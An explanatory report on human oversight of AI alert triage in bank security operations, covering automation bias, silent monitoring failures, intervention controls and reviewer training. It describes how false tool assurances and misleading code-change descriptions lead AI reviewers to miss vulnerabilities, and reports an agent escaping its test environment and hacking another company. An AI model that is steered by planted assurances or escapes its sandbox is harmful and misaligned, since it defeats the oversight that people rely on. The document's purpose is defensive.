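Agreement between two systems may not be independent confirmation, because one may have relied on the other's result. For example, an AI's draft may call a laptop clean because the AI read a malware scan that found nothing. Reviewers often treat this agreement as confirmation, which makes closing the alert seem safe.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models treat the output of another tool. They asked models to judge whether short pieces of code were vulnerable to attack. Most of the instructions included notes from an analysis tool, some of which were deliberately false. These false notes either reported a missing safety check as present (false assurances) or an existing check as missing (false alarms). The study covered 16,572 judgements by eleven model configurations from four companies.

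DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable code when the notes were true, but only 64% when they contained false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models tested later lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The models seem to have been capable of detecting false assurances but often did not check them. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to verify each claim, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. They suggest that a warning prompts the model to search, while a reassurance gives it a reason to stop.

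This matters for any bank that counts an AI and the tool it consults as two checks. The chance that both miss a problem is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

Suppose the tool gives a false assurance about one vulnerability in ten. Liu and Gao found that the DeepSeek model missed 36% of vulnerabilities when given false assurances, so the tool and the model would both fail on 3.6% of vulnerabilities. A bank would expect only 2.5% if it assumed that the model's miss rate stayed at 25% when the tool was wrong.

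A few models flagged nearly all code as vulnerable, so a false assurance from the tool had little effect on them, but they were also poor at recognising safe code. One, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, appeared unaffected in the first sample but lost 11 points in a later one.

Instructing the model to treat assurances as claims to verify did not reliably help. It raised accuracy by 18 points in the first sample, but the gain on new code was smaller and could have been chance. Having the model decide before it saw the notes also did little against false assurances. A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then made its judgement with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on code it had not seen before. For Qwen-Plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically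 significant.

Liu and Gao tested code review with notes they had falsified themselves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to security alerts. But a triage assistant uses tools in much the same way, and many of the tools' results are reassuring, such as "scan clean" or "address not on any threat list". When an AI recommends closing an alert, the reviewer should check these results first.

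Attackers benefit when an AI tool wrongly reports that something is safe. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which misleading descriptions attached to code changes caused AI reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities.

Two checks are reasonably independent when they use different data and each is done without access to the other's result, such as calling a laptop's owner and searching the firewall logs. Two language models that read the same summary do not meet this standard, even if different companies built them.

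### When nothing appears on the screen

A reviewer can only question recommendations she receives. In a silent failure, the system never examines some cases, so it produces neither an alert nor an error message for them. In 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined two banks over long-running failures of this kind. The FCA did not attribute either failure to AI, but AI triage depends on the same kinds of data feeds and lists.

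Sanctions screening compares customers with a government list of people and organisations subject to financial sanctions. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling Bank, a digital bank, Starling's screening software had been misconfigured since July 2017. The software compared individual customers only with listed people who were UK citizens or residents, 39 of the 3,088 on the list.

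From July 2022 to the end of January 2023, the software produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers. Starling discovered this only when its compliance and risk staff began a full review in January 2023. After correcting the fault, the bank rescreened 3.5 million customers and received about 48,000 alerts. At least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account.

The FCA had already warned Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, which contradicted the bank's own policy. The bank also had no formal way to test the software and no reports on how many alerts it produced. The £29 million fine also covered accounts that Starling had opened for high-risk customers in breach of a restriction.

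Metro Bank had a fault in the data it sent to its anti-money-laundering software. The software could process a payment only if it already held a record of the customer's account. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, a mismatch in dates left the account record out of the daily feed. The software then rejected that customer's payments until the account record was updated.

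The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro found that the bank had failed to monitor over 60 million transactions worth more than £51 billion between June 2016 and December 2020. These were about 6% of all its transactions, and most went unmonitored because of a date fault. The FCA fined Metro £16.7 million.

Some of Metro's staff noticed that the software was rejecting records and told a senior member of the bank's financial crime committee in 2017. In January 2018 the committee agreed to a review, but it then removed the review from the final minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated", so nobody was assigned to investigate it. That spring, an internal report warned that the bank did not compare its source records with those in the monitoring software, so a record "may fail silently".

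Another Metro committee ranked the problem among its top five risks. In August 2018 the committee left it with a junior employee who was moving to another team, and stopped tracking it. Metro found the date fault in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its core banking system.

Such faults are probably not unusual. The *Metro Bank* commentary by the law firm Hickman & Rose notes that the FCA had also criticised the automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within three years, and that problems with incoming data seemed to recur.

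### Checks that expose a silent failure

In December 2020 Metro introduced a daily reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of records that ought to match. Its software now checks that:

records sent = records accepted + records rejected

Staff receive an email if the totals differ, which alerts them to records that disappear on the way. This check alone might not have caught the date fault, because rejected payments count towards the total, so the two sides could have balanced every day.

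A bank therefore also needs to watch the number of rejections. At Metro this number was hard to interpret because it included thousands of internal bookkeeping entries a day that never needed monitoring. The bank removed these from the feed only in December 2020. When such entries are excluded, the effect of the date fault shows clearly. The FCA reports that rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019, the month Metro fixed the fault, to 438 in August.

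The most direct check is to compare what the software should cover with what it does cover. Metro did this for the first time in July 2019 and found about 238,000 accounts missing from its monitoring software. Starling could have compared the number of people on the published sanctions list with the number on the list its software was using.

A bank should also set a minimum expected number of alerts. If alerts arrive independently at an average of *λ* a week, the chance of receiving none in *n* weeks is:

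P(no alerts) = *e*^(−*λn*)

If a bank usually gets two sanctions alerts a week, the chance of four weeks without one is about 0.03%, so a month without alerts is worth investigating. This check detects a system that suddenly stops raising alerts, but it is weaker at detecting one that has always missed most cases, because the low number of alerts will look normal.

Testing with a known case can reveal both problems. Starling could have entered a fictional customer with the details of a listed person living abroad and checked whether an alert appeared. The same method works for a SOC. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to measure the SOC's performance, including both its detection software and its analysts.

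| Check | Likely result at Starling | Likely result at Metro |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the source with what the software covers | 39 of 3,088 listed people | About 238,000 missing accounts |
| Count rejected records | Nothing unusual, since rejection was not the cause | More than a million a month |
| Set a minimum number of alerts | No alerts about individuals for seven months | Perhaps nothing, since the software still monitored about 94% of transactions |
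| Enter a known case | No alert for a listed person living abroad | No alert for suspicious payments from an account used on its first day |

Each check has gaps, so a bank needs more than one. A SOC can make a comparison like Metro's by checking the number of computers the bank owns against the number whose security software has reported in the past day. If a fault cut the invented bank's alerts from 2,000 a day to 1,200, its reviewers would receive about 130 escalations instead of 217, and they might mistake the drop for a quiet shift.

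Engineers will usually run these checks, but reviewers may be the first to notice that a familiar kind of alert has stopped arriving. They need a place to report it, and the report should stay open until a named person answers it with evidence. Metro's committee would not keep the problem on its list without proof, and comparing two lists of accounts would probably have provided that proof.

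## How and when to intervene

A reviewer who recognises a bad recommendation can reject it, but she may also be able to change or postpone the proposed action, stop the system, undo an action already taken, or pass the decision to someone else. The bank has to arrange the permissions and tools for each option before an alert arrives.

### Six interventions

| Intervention | Example | Authority she needs | Access she needs | Time it takes |
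|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Refuse to isolate a laptop | To refuse without a manager's consent | The original logs | Minutes, before the action runs |
| Modify | Block one outside address instead of isolating a server | To choose a different action | Controls for smaller actions | Longer than rejecting, since she has to work out the alternative |
| Delay | Hold a payment while she phones the customer | To postpone an action, up to a set limit | A pause control that shows when the pause ends | Seconds to start |
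| Halt the system | Stop an agent that is isolating one machine after another | To stop a tool that other teams rely on | A stop control that works without the agent | Seconds, if the control is ready |
| Reverse | Reconnect a laptop | To undo what an agent or colleague did | A record of what changed and the permissions to change it back | Minutes to days |
| Escalate | Ask the incident manager to decide | None beyond her normal job | A phone number that someone answers at 2:10 a.m. | As long as the other person takes |

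If an approval screen has only "approve" and "reject" buttons, the reviewer cannot modify the proposed action. A reviewer who agrees that a server is infected but thinks isolating it is excessive must either approve the isolation or do nothing.

If software delays an action so that staff can review it, the firm needs to set what happens when the time runs out. A system that isolates a server after ten minutes unless someone objects is human-on-the-loop, even if the bank calls it human-in-the-loop, because nobody has to approve the isolation.

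A bank may need to stop an AI system even when engineers see no fault. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* notes that an AI system can take harmful actions while still running normally in a technical sense. An analyst may be the first to notice those actions, so she needs permission to stop the system before an engineer confirms the problem. If an outside company runs the system, the bank also needs a contract that lets it restrict or end the system's use.

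Reversing an action restores a setting but may not repair the damage. Suppose a faulty rule makes an agent block 40 customers' payments, and one customer complains. Unblocking her account leaves 39 customers with the same problem. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes steps the OCC suggests a bank may take after such a "misfire", including identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and having someone independently verify that the remediation is complete.

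### Which actions need approval first

Requiring approval before an action gives an attacker more time. Reviewing it afterwards leaves any mistake in place until someone finds it. The better choice depends on how easily the bank can reverse the action and on how much harm a delay could do. A bank could use the following rule of thumb:

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting could do serious harm |
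|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | One person approves first | The action runs at once and a person reviews it soon afterwards |
| **Hard to reverse** | Two people approve first | A smaller, reversible step runs at once and two people decide on the rest |

The earlier method of comparing the expected costs of two mistakes also helps with borderline cases. Let *p* again be the probability that the attack is real, *H* the harm an attacker could do while the bank waits for approval, and *W* the harm a wrong action would do before a reviewer reversed it. If the reviewer always judges correctly, acting at once is better when:

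*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose approval takes 20 minutes and the probability of an attack is 9%. An attacker on a laptop might do £20,000 of harm in that time, while isolating the laptop wrongly might cost £50 of an employee's work. The expected cost of waiting is £1,800, against about £46 for acting at once, so the software should isolate the laptop without waiting for approval.

For a payments server, suppose the attacker could do £1 million of harm and a wrong isolation would cost £200,000. At the current 9% probability of an attack, waiting has an expected cost of £90,000 and acting at once £182,000, so the bank should wait. But if further evidence raises the probability to 43%, the expected cost is £430,000 for waiting and £114,000 for acting at once. A rule that requires approval to isolate the server therefore needs an emergency exception, or approvers who can respond much faster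 than 20 minutes.

Four common actions show how the rule might work:

| Action | Difficulty of reversing it | Harm from waiting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop | Low, since the bank can reconnect it in minutes | An intruder may reach other machines | The software acts at once, and an analyst reviews the isolation within 15 minutes |
| Disabling an administrator's account | High if automated jobs use the account or no other administrator can restore it | An intruder could switch off the bank's defences | The software ends the account's open sessions at once, and two people decide whether to disable it |
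| Blocking a customer's payments | Low for a short hold on one payment, higher for a block on the whole account | Stolen money may be impossible to recover | The software holds the suspicious payment at once, and a fraud analyst approves any wider block |
| Shutting down a payment service | High, since customers will miss deadlines | An intruder may be sending payments | Staff first isolate the affected part if they can, and the incident manager and the head of payments decide on a full shutdown |

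The same action can be harder to reverse for some targets than for others, so it may need to be handled differently. A single analyst could reasonably block a personal account, but the bank might want a second person to approve blocking the account of a company that has to pay 900 employees that afternoon.

The second person is most useful if she knows something the first does not. The head of payments, for example, knows which deadlines fall in the next hour. The bank should also decide what happens if she does not answer her phone. It could let the incident manager act alone after ten minutes, provided he reports it immediately.

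### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Approval is a weak control if people can give it without taking in what they are approving. A trading error at Citigroup's London broker-dealer shows this, although it involved no AI recommendation. A trader typed a number into the wrong field, and the trading software processed the order.

On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's 2024 notice, the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked only one field, which showed the expected figure of −58,000,000 because a price feed was down and the software had multiplied the units by a default price of −1. Other fields on the screen showed the basket's actual value.

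At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down. A trader can override a limit set as a soft block, but not one set as a hard block. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), in its own notice, counted 65 hard blocks among the warnings. The trader overrode all the soft warnings. One of them was about the basket's total value but, because the price data was missing, showed only that the software could not find the total.

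The hard blocks stopped orders worth $248 billion. A second window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK". Other controls suspended most of these orders as they began to execute, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares. The trader then noticed the error on another system and, after several attempts, cancelled the rest at 09:10. The firm lost $48 million, and the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, puts the two regulators' combined fines at £61.6 million.

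Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* suggests that traders may have learned from the screen to override warnings without reading them. This is plausible, but the length of the list of 711 warnings cannot be the whole explanation, because the trader also approved a second, short window containing a figure that was obviously far too large. Forcing traders to scroll through every warning might not have prevented the error.

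A hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the error without relying on anyone to notice it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the error, with a limit of $4 billion.

A bank should display the main consequence of approving an AI recommendation, such as "this server processes card payments", beside the approve button. It should also set hard limits on what one reviewer can approve, since some reviewers will approve without reading even a clear message.

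### Approval triggers for AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of actions before anyone reads about the first, so it needs limits that stop it automatically. The FSB's June draft suggests that firms define which actions are prohibited and which need a person's approval, including high-risk actions and any step outside the agent's original scope. For an agent that can isolate machines and hold payments, the bank might require approval when:

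- The target is on a list of critical systems or administrators' accounts.
- The agent has already isolated five machines in the past ten minutes.
- The payments it is holding would exceed £50,000 in total.
- It asks to use a tool or database that this kind of case does not normally need.
- Reviewers have reversed more than two of its last 50 actions.

Limits on totals are easy to overlook. Citigroup had a hard block on the value of each order, but none on the whole basket. A bank could make the same mistake by allowing an agent to isolate any single laptop without limiting how many it can isolate in total. If a faulty detection rule flagged 200 laptops, the agent could disconnect a whole department.

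Separate software should enforce these limits, because an instruction to ask for approval gives little protection if the agent has the passwords and permissions to act without it. CNA reports that policymakers have become more worried about AI systems bypassing safeguards, partly because an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. For financial transactions, the FSB's draft suggests dual authorisation above a certain value. It also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each transaction.

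Limits can also become too loose over time. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the 2022 error. If a bank relaxes an agent's limits during a busy week, it should set a date for restoring the old limits.

Adding more triggers for human approval can weaken the control. An analyst who receives 60 approval requests in an eight-hour shift gets one every eight minutes on top of her other work, and will probably start approving them from habit. The bank should count how often each trigger fires and require approval only for actions where a refusal would prevent serious harm.

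### What analysts think of shared control

An agent that investigates a case, stops for approval and then continues shares the task with its reviewer, which analysts may dislike. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 SOC analysts about how they wanted to handle tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated, and expressed little desire for anything in between.

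The survey measured preferences, so it does not show that shared control leads to worse decisions. Its most worrying implication is that analysts may treat an approval step they dislike as a formality. One reason could be that they take responsibility for a decision without having done the investigation themselves.

A bank can avoid some of this by assigning whole actions to either software or people. Software could isolate ordinary laptops without prior approval, and an analyst could review the isolations afterwards. People could make every decision about payments servers, using AI only to gather evidence. This would be closer to what the analysts wanted, though someone would still have to supervise the automated work. The bank should not base the amount of risk customers bear on the analysts' preferences.

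Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that analysts are more likely to accept it. This may be difficult, because it usually involves a period of shared control, which analysts dislike. The bank could shorten that period by automating one kind of action at a time and telling staff in advance what evidence it would need to end the approval step.

### How much work the staff can review

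The invented bank's AI escalates 217 alerts a day. If a proper investigation takes 20 minutes, the analysts need:

217 × 20 / 60 ≈ 72 hours a day

An analyst who spends six hours of an eight-hour shift on reviews can handle 18 alerts, so the bank needs 12 analysts on duty each day. If each analyst works five days a week, the bank needs about 17 to cover all seven days, before allowing for holidays or illness.

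The AI also closes 1,783 alerts a day. Checking each for two minutes would take analysts about 59 hours, or ten more analyst shifts, and they would find at most one real attack. The bank could instead check only the closures on critical systems. If one closure in 20 were on a critical system, these checks would take about three hours a day.

When staffing falls short, the analysts can either let alerts wait or spend less time on each one:

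| Analysts on duty each day | Alerts waiting after a week, at 20 minutes each | Real attacks among them | Minutes per alert if analysts review all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 385 | 34 | 15 |
| 6 | 763 | 67 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,141 | 100 | 5 |

The figures assume that analysts take alerts in the order they arrive. A backlog is dangerous, but managers can see it. If six analysts instead spend only ten minutes on each alert, the queue is empty each evening and the records look complete, even though the analysts may have skipped the phone calls and log searches that would have exposed the AI's mistakes.

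Even a shift with enough staff on average can have long waits, because alerts arrive in bursts. For one analyst working alone, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on an alert:

average wait = handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of her time that alerts take up. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that handling times vary widely. If alerts take an average of 20 minutes to handle and the analyst is busy 80% of the time, an alert waits an average of 80 minutes before she starts on it. If she is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is three hours. A lone night analyst could not reliably review every laptop isolation within 15 minutes, even though she would have some free time on most shifts.

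The operator can still deal with urgent alerts first. According to the PRA, Citigroup lost $2.7 million in May 2018 partly because its staff worked through alerts in sequence. A client wanted matching orders to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both for being too large. The monitoring desk split the buy order and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert about the rejected sell order until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning. The desk's software did not rank alerts by value or urgency, or link the two orders.

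Firms also need to do more than name someone to cover for absent staff. During the 2022 error, the team that normally monitored such trades was on scheduled leave. The desk covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, then waited four hours before following up.

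### Working without the AI

If an analyst halts the AI triage system, people have to sort the alerts it would have closed. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 alerts a day would take about 667 hours, roughly nine times the normal workload. Even at two minutes each, they would take 67 hours. An analyst who knows this may hesitate to stop a system that is clearly making mistakes.

A partial halt is often more practical than a full one. The FSB's draft describes "kill switches" that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. The bank could first withdraw the AI's power to isolate machines but keep its recommendations. If the AI was wrongly closing alerts, the bank could also stop it from closing them, but only on the affected systems. Suppose the AI misjudges software at a lender the bank has just bought, whose machines produce 100 alerts a day. Staff would need about 33 hours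 of work to review each day's alerts from that lender, while the AI could continue to sort alerts from the bank's other systems.

The bank needs a written order of work for when the AI system is halted completely. Analysts might first review alerts about payment systems and administrators' accounts, then use older fixed rules to sort the rest, and record which alerts nobody has examined. They also need direct access to the logs, because those who normally use the AI assistant to search them may lose that tool in the halt.

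The bank should name someone outside the shift to approve restarting the system, because the growing backlog will put the team under pressure to switch the AI back on. Before approving the restart, that person should see the system correctly handle the cases it got wrong, along with some similar ones.

### Staff who stop a system and turn out to be wrong

A bank that follows its own decision rules will sometimes block legitimate activity. In the earlier account takeover example, the analyst was right to freeze the account at a 43% probability of a takeover, even though 57% of such freezes would affect accounts that had not been taken over. If the bank punished her for those mistakes, it would be punishing her for following its policy.

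If analysts had to explain mistaken overrides but not mistaken approvals, they would learn to approve what the AI recommends, because an analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the system, while one who overrides a correct recommendation can cite only her own judgement. This would make it hard to meet the FSB's condition that reviewers have an incentive to intervene.

The bank can promise in writing that staff will not face discipline or a worse appraisal for a mistaken stop if they acted within their authority and honestly recorded their reasons at the time. The promise should cover halting a whole system as well as rejecting one recommendation. It should not cover someone who stops a system to avoid work or deliberately ignores evidence.

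The record matters because people who know how an incident ended tend to think the outcome was obvious. A manager reviewing the decision could use the record to judge whether the stop was reasonable, given what the analyst knew at the time, before learning whether the attack was real. The record can also help the bank with its supervisors. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that approval and intervention records can help show whether oversight was effective.

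Managers may object that this protection makes careless stops more likely, which can leave customers unable to pay their rent. The bank should compensate those customers whether or not the analyst acted reasonably. If one analyst makes many mistaken stops, her manager can look for a pattern and give her more training or narrower authority. Managers should examine mistaken approvals just as closely, or approving will remain the safer choice for the analyst.

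## Training methods and the evidence for them

Experiments suggest that reviewers learn more from working with an AI that makes mistakes than from just being told that it makes them, although telling them is the simplest training method. The participants in these experiments were mostly students, doctors and volunteers, and hardly any worked in security.

Training can make people check AI recommendations more thoroughly, and it can reduce the number of wrong ones they accept. A bank needs that reduction, but more thorough checking is easier to achieve and doesn't guarantee it. An analyst may open every log she was trained to open and still approve the wrong action.

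| Method | What the trainee does | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or course | Learns how AI systems fail and why people over-rely on them | She knows which mistakes to expect |
| Failure practice | Works with an AI that makes mistakes, and finds out which ones she missed | Seeing an error lowers her trust more than hearing about one |
| Attack-rich practice | Sorts a batch of alerts that contains many real attacks, with immediate feedback | She gets used to finding attacks, so she searches for longer |
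| Deciding first | Records her own answer before she sees the AI's | The AI's answer cannot anchor a judgement she has already made |
| Simulated incident | Handles a staged attack with colleagues and the AI | She practises halting the system and working without it |

### Warnings and AI courses

Researchers in Berlin have studied trust in automation with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm and proposes a diagnosis. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels and gas flows, but each reading disappears after ten seconds, and they have two smaller tasks to do at the same time. The participants' work is quite similar to alert triage.

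*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with 23 engineering students on this simulation. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. About half then trained with an aid that worked perfectly. In the later test, 80% of this group missed the first fault that the aid did not flag. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough.

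Teaching people about particular kinds of error may still help, as it did in Skitka's second experiment, even if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training cannot prevent automation bias.

Doctors remained vulnerable even after a much longer course. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The results paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

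| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the advice did no harm on the three cases where it was correct, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

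The trial shows that a bank cannot assume 20 hours of training will make its analysts resist bad advice. It does not show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

A bank also cannot judge a course by how much people learn about AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which participants played the part of a language model in training. They scored 55.2 on an AI literacy questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for a control group, and the biggest gain was in understanding data. The groups did not differ significantly on the two items about AI persuasion, and the questionnaire did not measure whether participants would reject a wrong answer.

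AI courses may still help people benefit from correct advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more after AI literacy training. Medical educators have also begun to add practice to lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students learned about AI's capabilities and limits, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

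On-screen cues about an AI's reliability helped doctors who had already taken a course in using AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

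A bank could copy the traffic light, but it works only if the other models detect the mistake. They may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to make. A false green light could make the wrong recommendation more convincing.

Knowing the job probably protects people from wrong AI suggestions better than knowing about AI does. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8% and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found, in a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, that more radiology training was strongly protective, though the sample was too small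 for a reliable estimate. For a security analyst, the equivalent might be a week spent learning what normal PowerShell commands look like.

### Practice with an AI that fails

The other students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment received the same warning but trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults. After each practice session, the researchers told them which faults they had failed to detect. In the test, these students checked the system's readings more often when no alarm was on, making about 19 clicks a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only heard the warning. Only 18% of them missed the first unannounced fault.

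Participants who had practiced with missed alarms were no better at rejecting a false diagnosis. About 74% of all participants followed the one at the end of the test, with almost no difference between the groups. The practice had taught trainees to watch only for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave false diagnoses. Those trainees checked diagnoses more carefully afterwards, but did not monitor for problems more when the aid gave no alarm.

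A bank's practice cases therefore need to include every kind of error the bank wants analysts to catch. An analyst who has practised only on alerts the AI wrongly labelled malicious may learn nothing about alerts it wrongly closed.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) tested whether seeing a false diagnosis helps people reject a later one. Their 88 engineering students had spent about four hours learning to find faults by hand and had passed a test of that skill on another day. The researchers told them all that the diagnostic aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a false one.

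| Experiment | Result | Warning only | Warning and experience of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Evidence checked, as a share of what was needed | 92% | 97% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Followed the final false diagnosis | 20% | 5% |

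The drop from 20% to 5% is the best evidence that failure practice reduces final errors as well as improving checking. The difference is between nine people out of 44 and two out of 44, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The more careful group's average time to accept or reject a diagnosis was not longer by a statistically significant amount.

Whether the benefit lasts is less clear. After five correct diagnoses, six of the 22 students who had not experienced a failure earlier followed a false diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, three students without that experience and two with it followed the false diagnosis. The groups are too small to prove that the effect faded, but a bank has no reason from these results to think that one practice session a year would be enough. Both experiments tested people on the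 same day they experienced the failures.

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the people who had only heard the warning caught up with the others by the second unannounced fault. They seem to have learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. An analyst could learn the same lesson on the job, but only if somebody tells her that she missed something.

Checking more evidence did not always prevent mistakes. Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis in the 2010 experiment, six had skipped some of the evidence they needed. The other five had looked at all of it, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or nothing. Trainees can get into the habit of opening the right log without thinking. An exercise should therefore ask them to write down which log entry settles the case, and should not give credit merely for opening the log.

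Error rates vary a lot between these experiments. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that 21% of participants followed the false diagnosis in one of the 2008 studies and 75% in the other. Failure practice is likely to help a bank's analysts, but the bank cannot assume that they will make errors at the rates found in Berlin.

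### Practice with many real attacks

Practice with AI failures addresses trust in the AI, but people also miss rare targets when no AI is involved. In 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested ways to prevent this. Volunteers searching X-ray images of luggage missed a much larger share of weapons when 1% or 2% of the bags contained one than when half did.

Several attempts to improve the volunteers' searches failed. They did improve after a short run of bags in which weapons were common and they learned after each bag whether they had been right. The improvement lasted for a while when weapons were rare again and the volunteers searched without feedback.

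Wolfe and colleagues concluded that when weapons were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, although they were no worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer. The bursts of practice lowered that standard of evidence again, so the method also produces more false alarms.

That trade-off would be worthwhile for most banks. Suppose the invented bank's analysts recognise 14 of the 19 real attacks that the AI escalates each day, and that practice raises this to 16 but adds 20 unnecessary investigations. If missing an attack does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, recognising two more attacks prevents as much harm as 100 unnecessary investigations would cause, five times the harm done by the 20 added.

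A luggage image contains everything the searcher needs, but a security analyst has to decide which logs to open, so the practice might make her more willing to suspect an attack without helping her find the evidence. It is probably most useful before she reviews a sample of the alerts that the AI has closed, because real attacks are by far the rarest among those alerts.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

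*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists "cognitive forcing" among the ways to make people consider the evidence for themselves. The term covers any design that keeps people from quickly accepting the AI's answer, such as hiding it until they have given their own.

In the best-known trial, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos in 2021 asked 199 online participants to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation immediately, but didn't eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

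A smaller trial with professionals was less encouraging. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who first recorded their own findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it.

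A bank should therefore ask an analyst for a provisional note, such as "downloads a file, reason unclear", rather than a verdict she would have to retract. It should also give her an easy way to ask a colleague when she and the AI disagree.

Making a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation is more of a working rule than a form of training. These trials measured people while the software required this step, so they cannot show that anyone would keep doing it without the requirement. A bank that wants the benefit will probably have to build the step into the review screen.

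### Simulated incidents

In a simulated incident, a team can practise tasks that written cases cannot test, such as finding the control that stops an agent or waking a manager with the authority to shut down a payment service. Simulation training has strong support in medicine. In 2011, David Cook and colleagues reviewed 609 studies of its use with health professionals, most of which compared it with no training. They found large effects on knowledge and skills, and smaller but still useful effects on patients.

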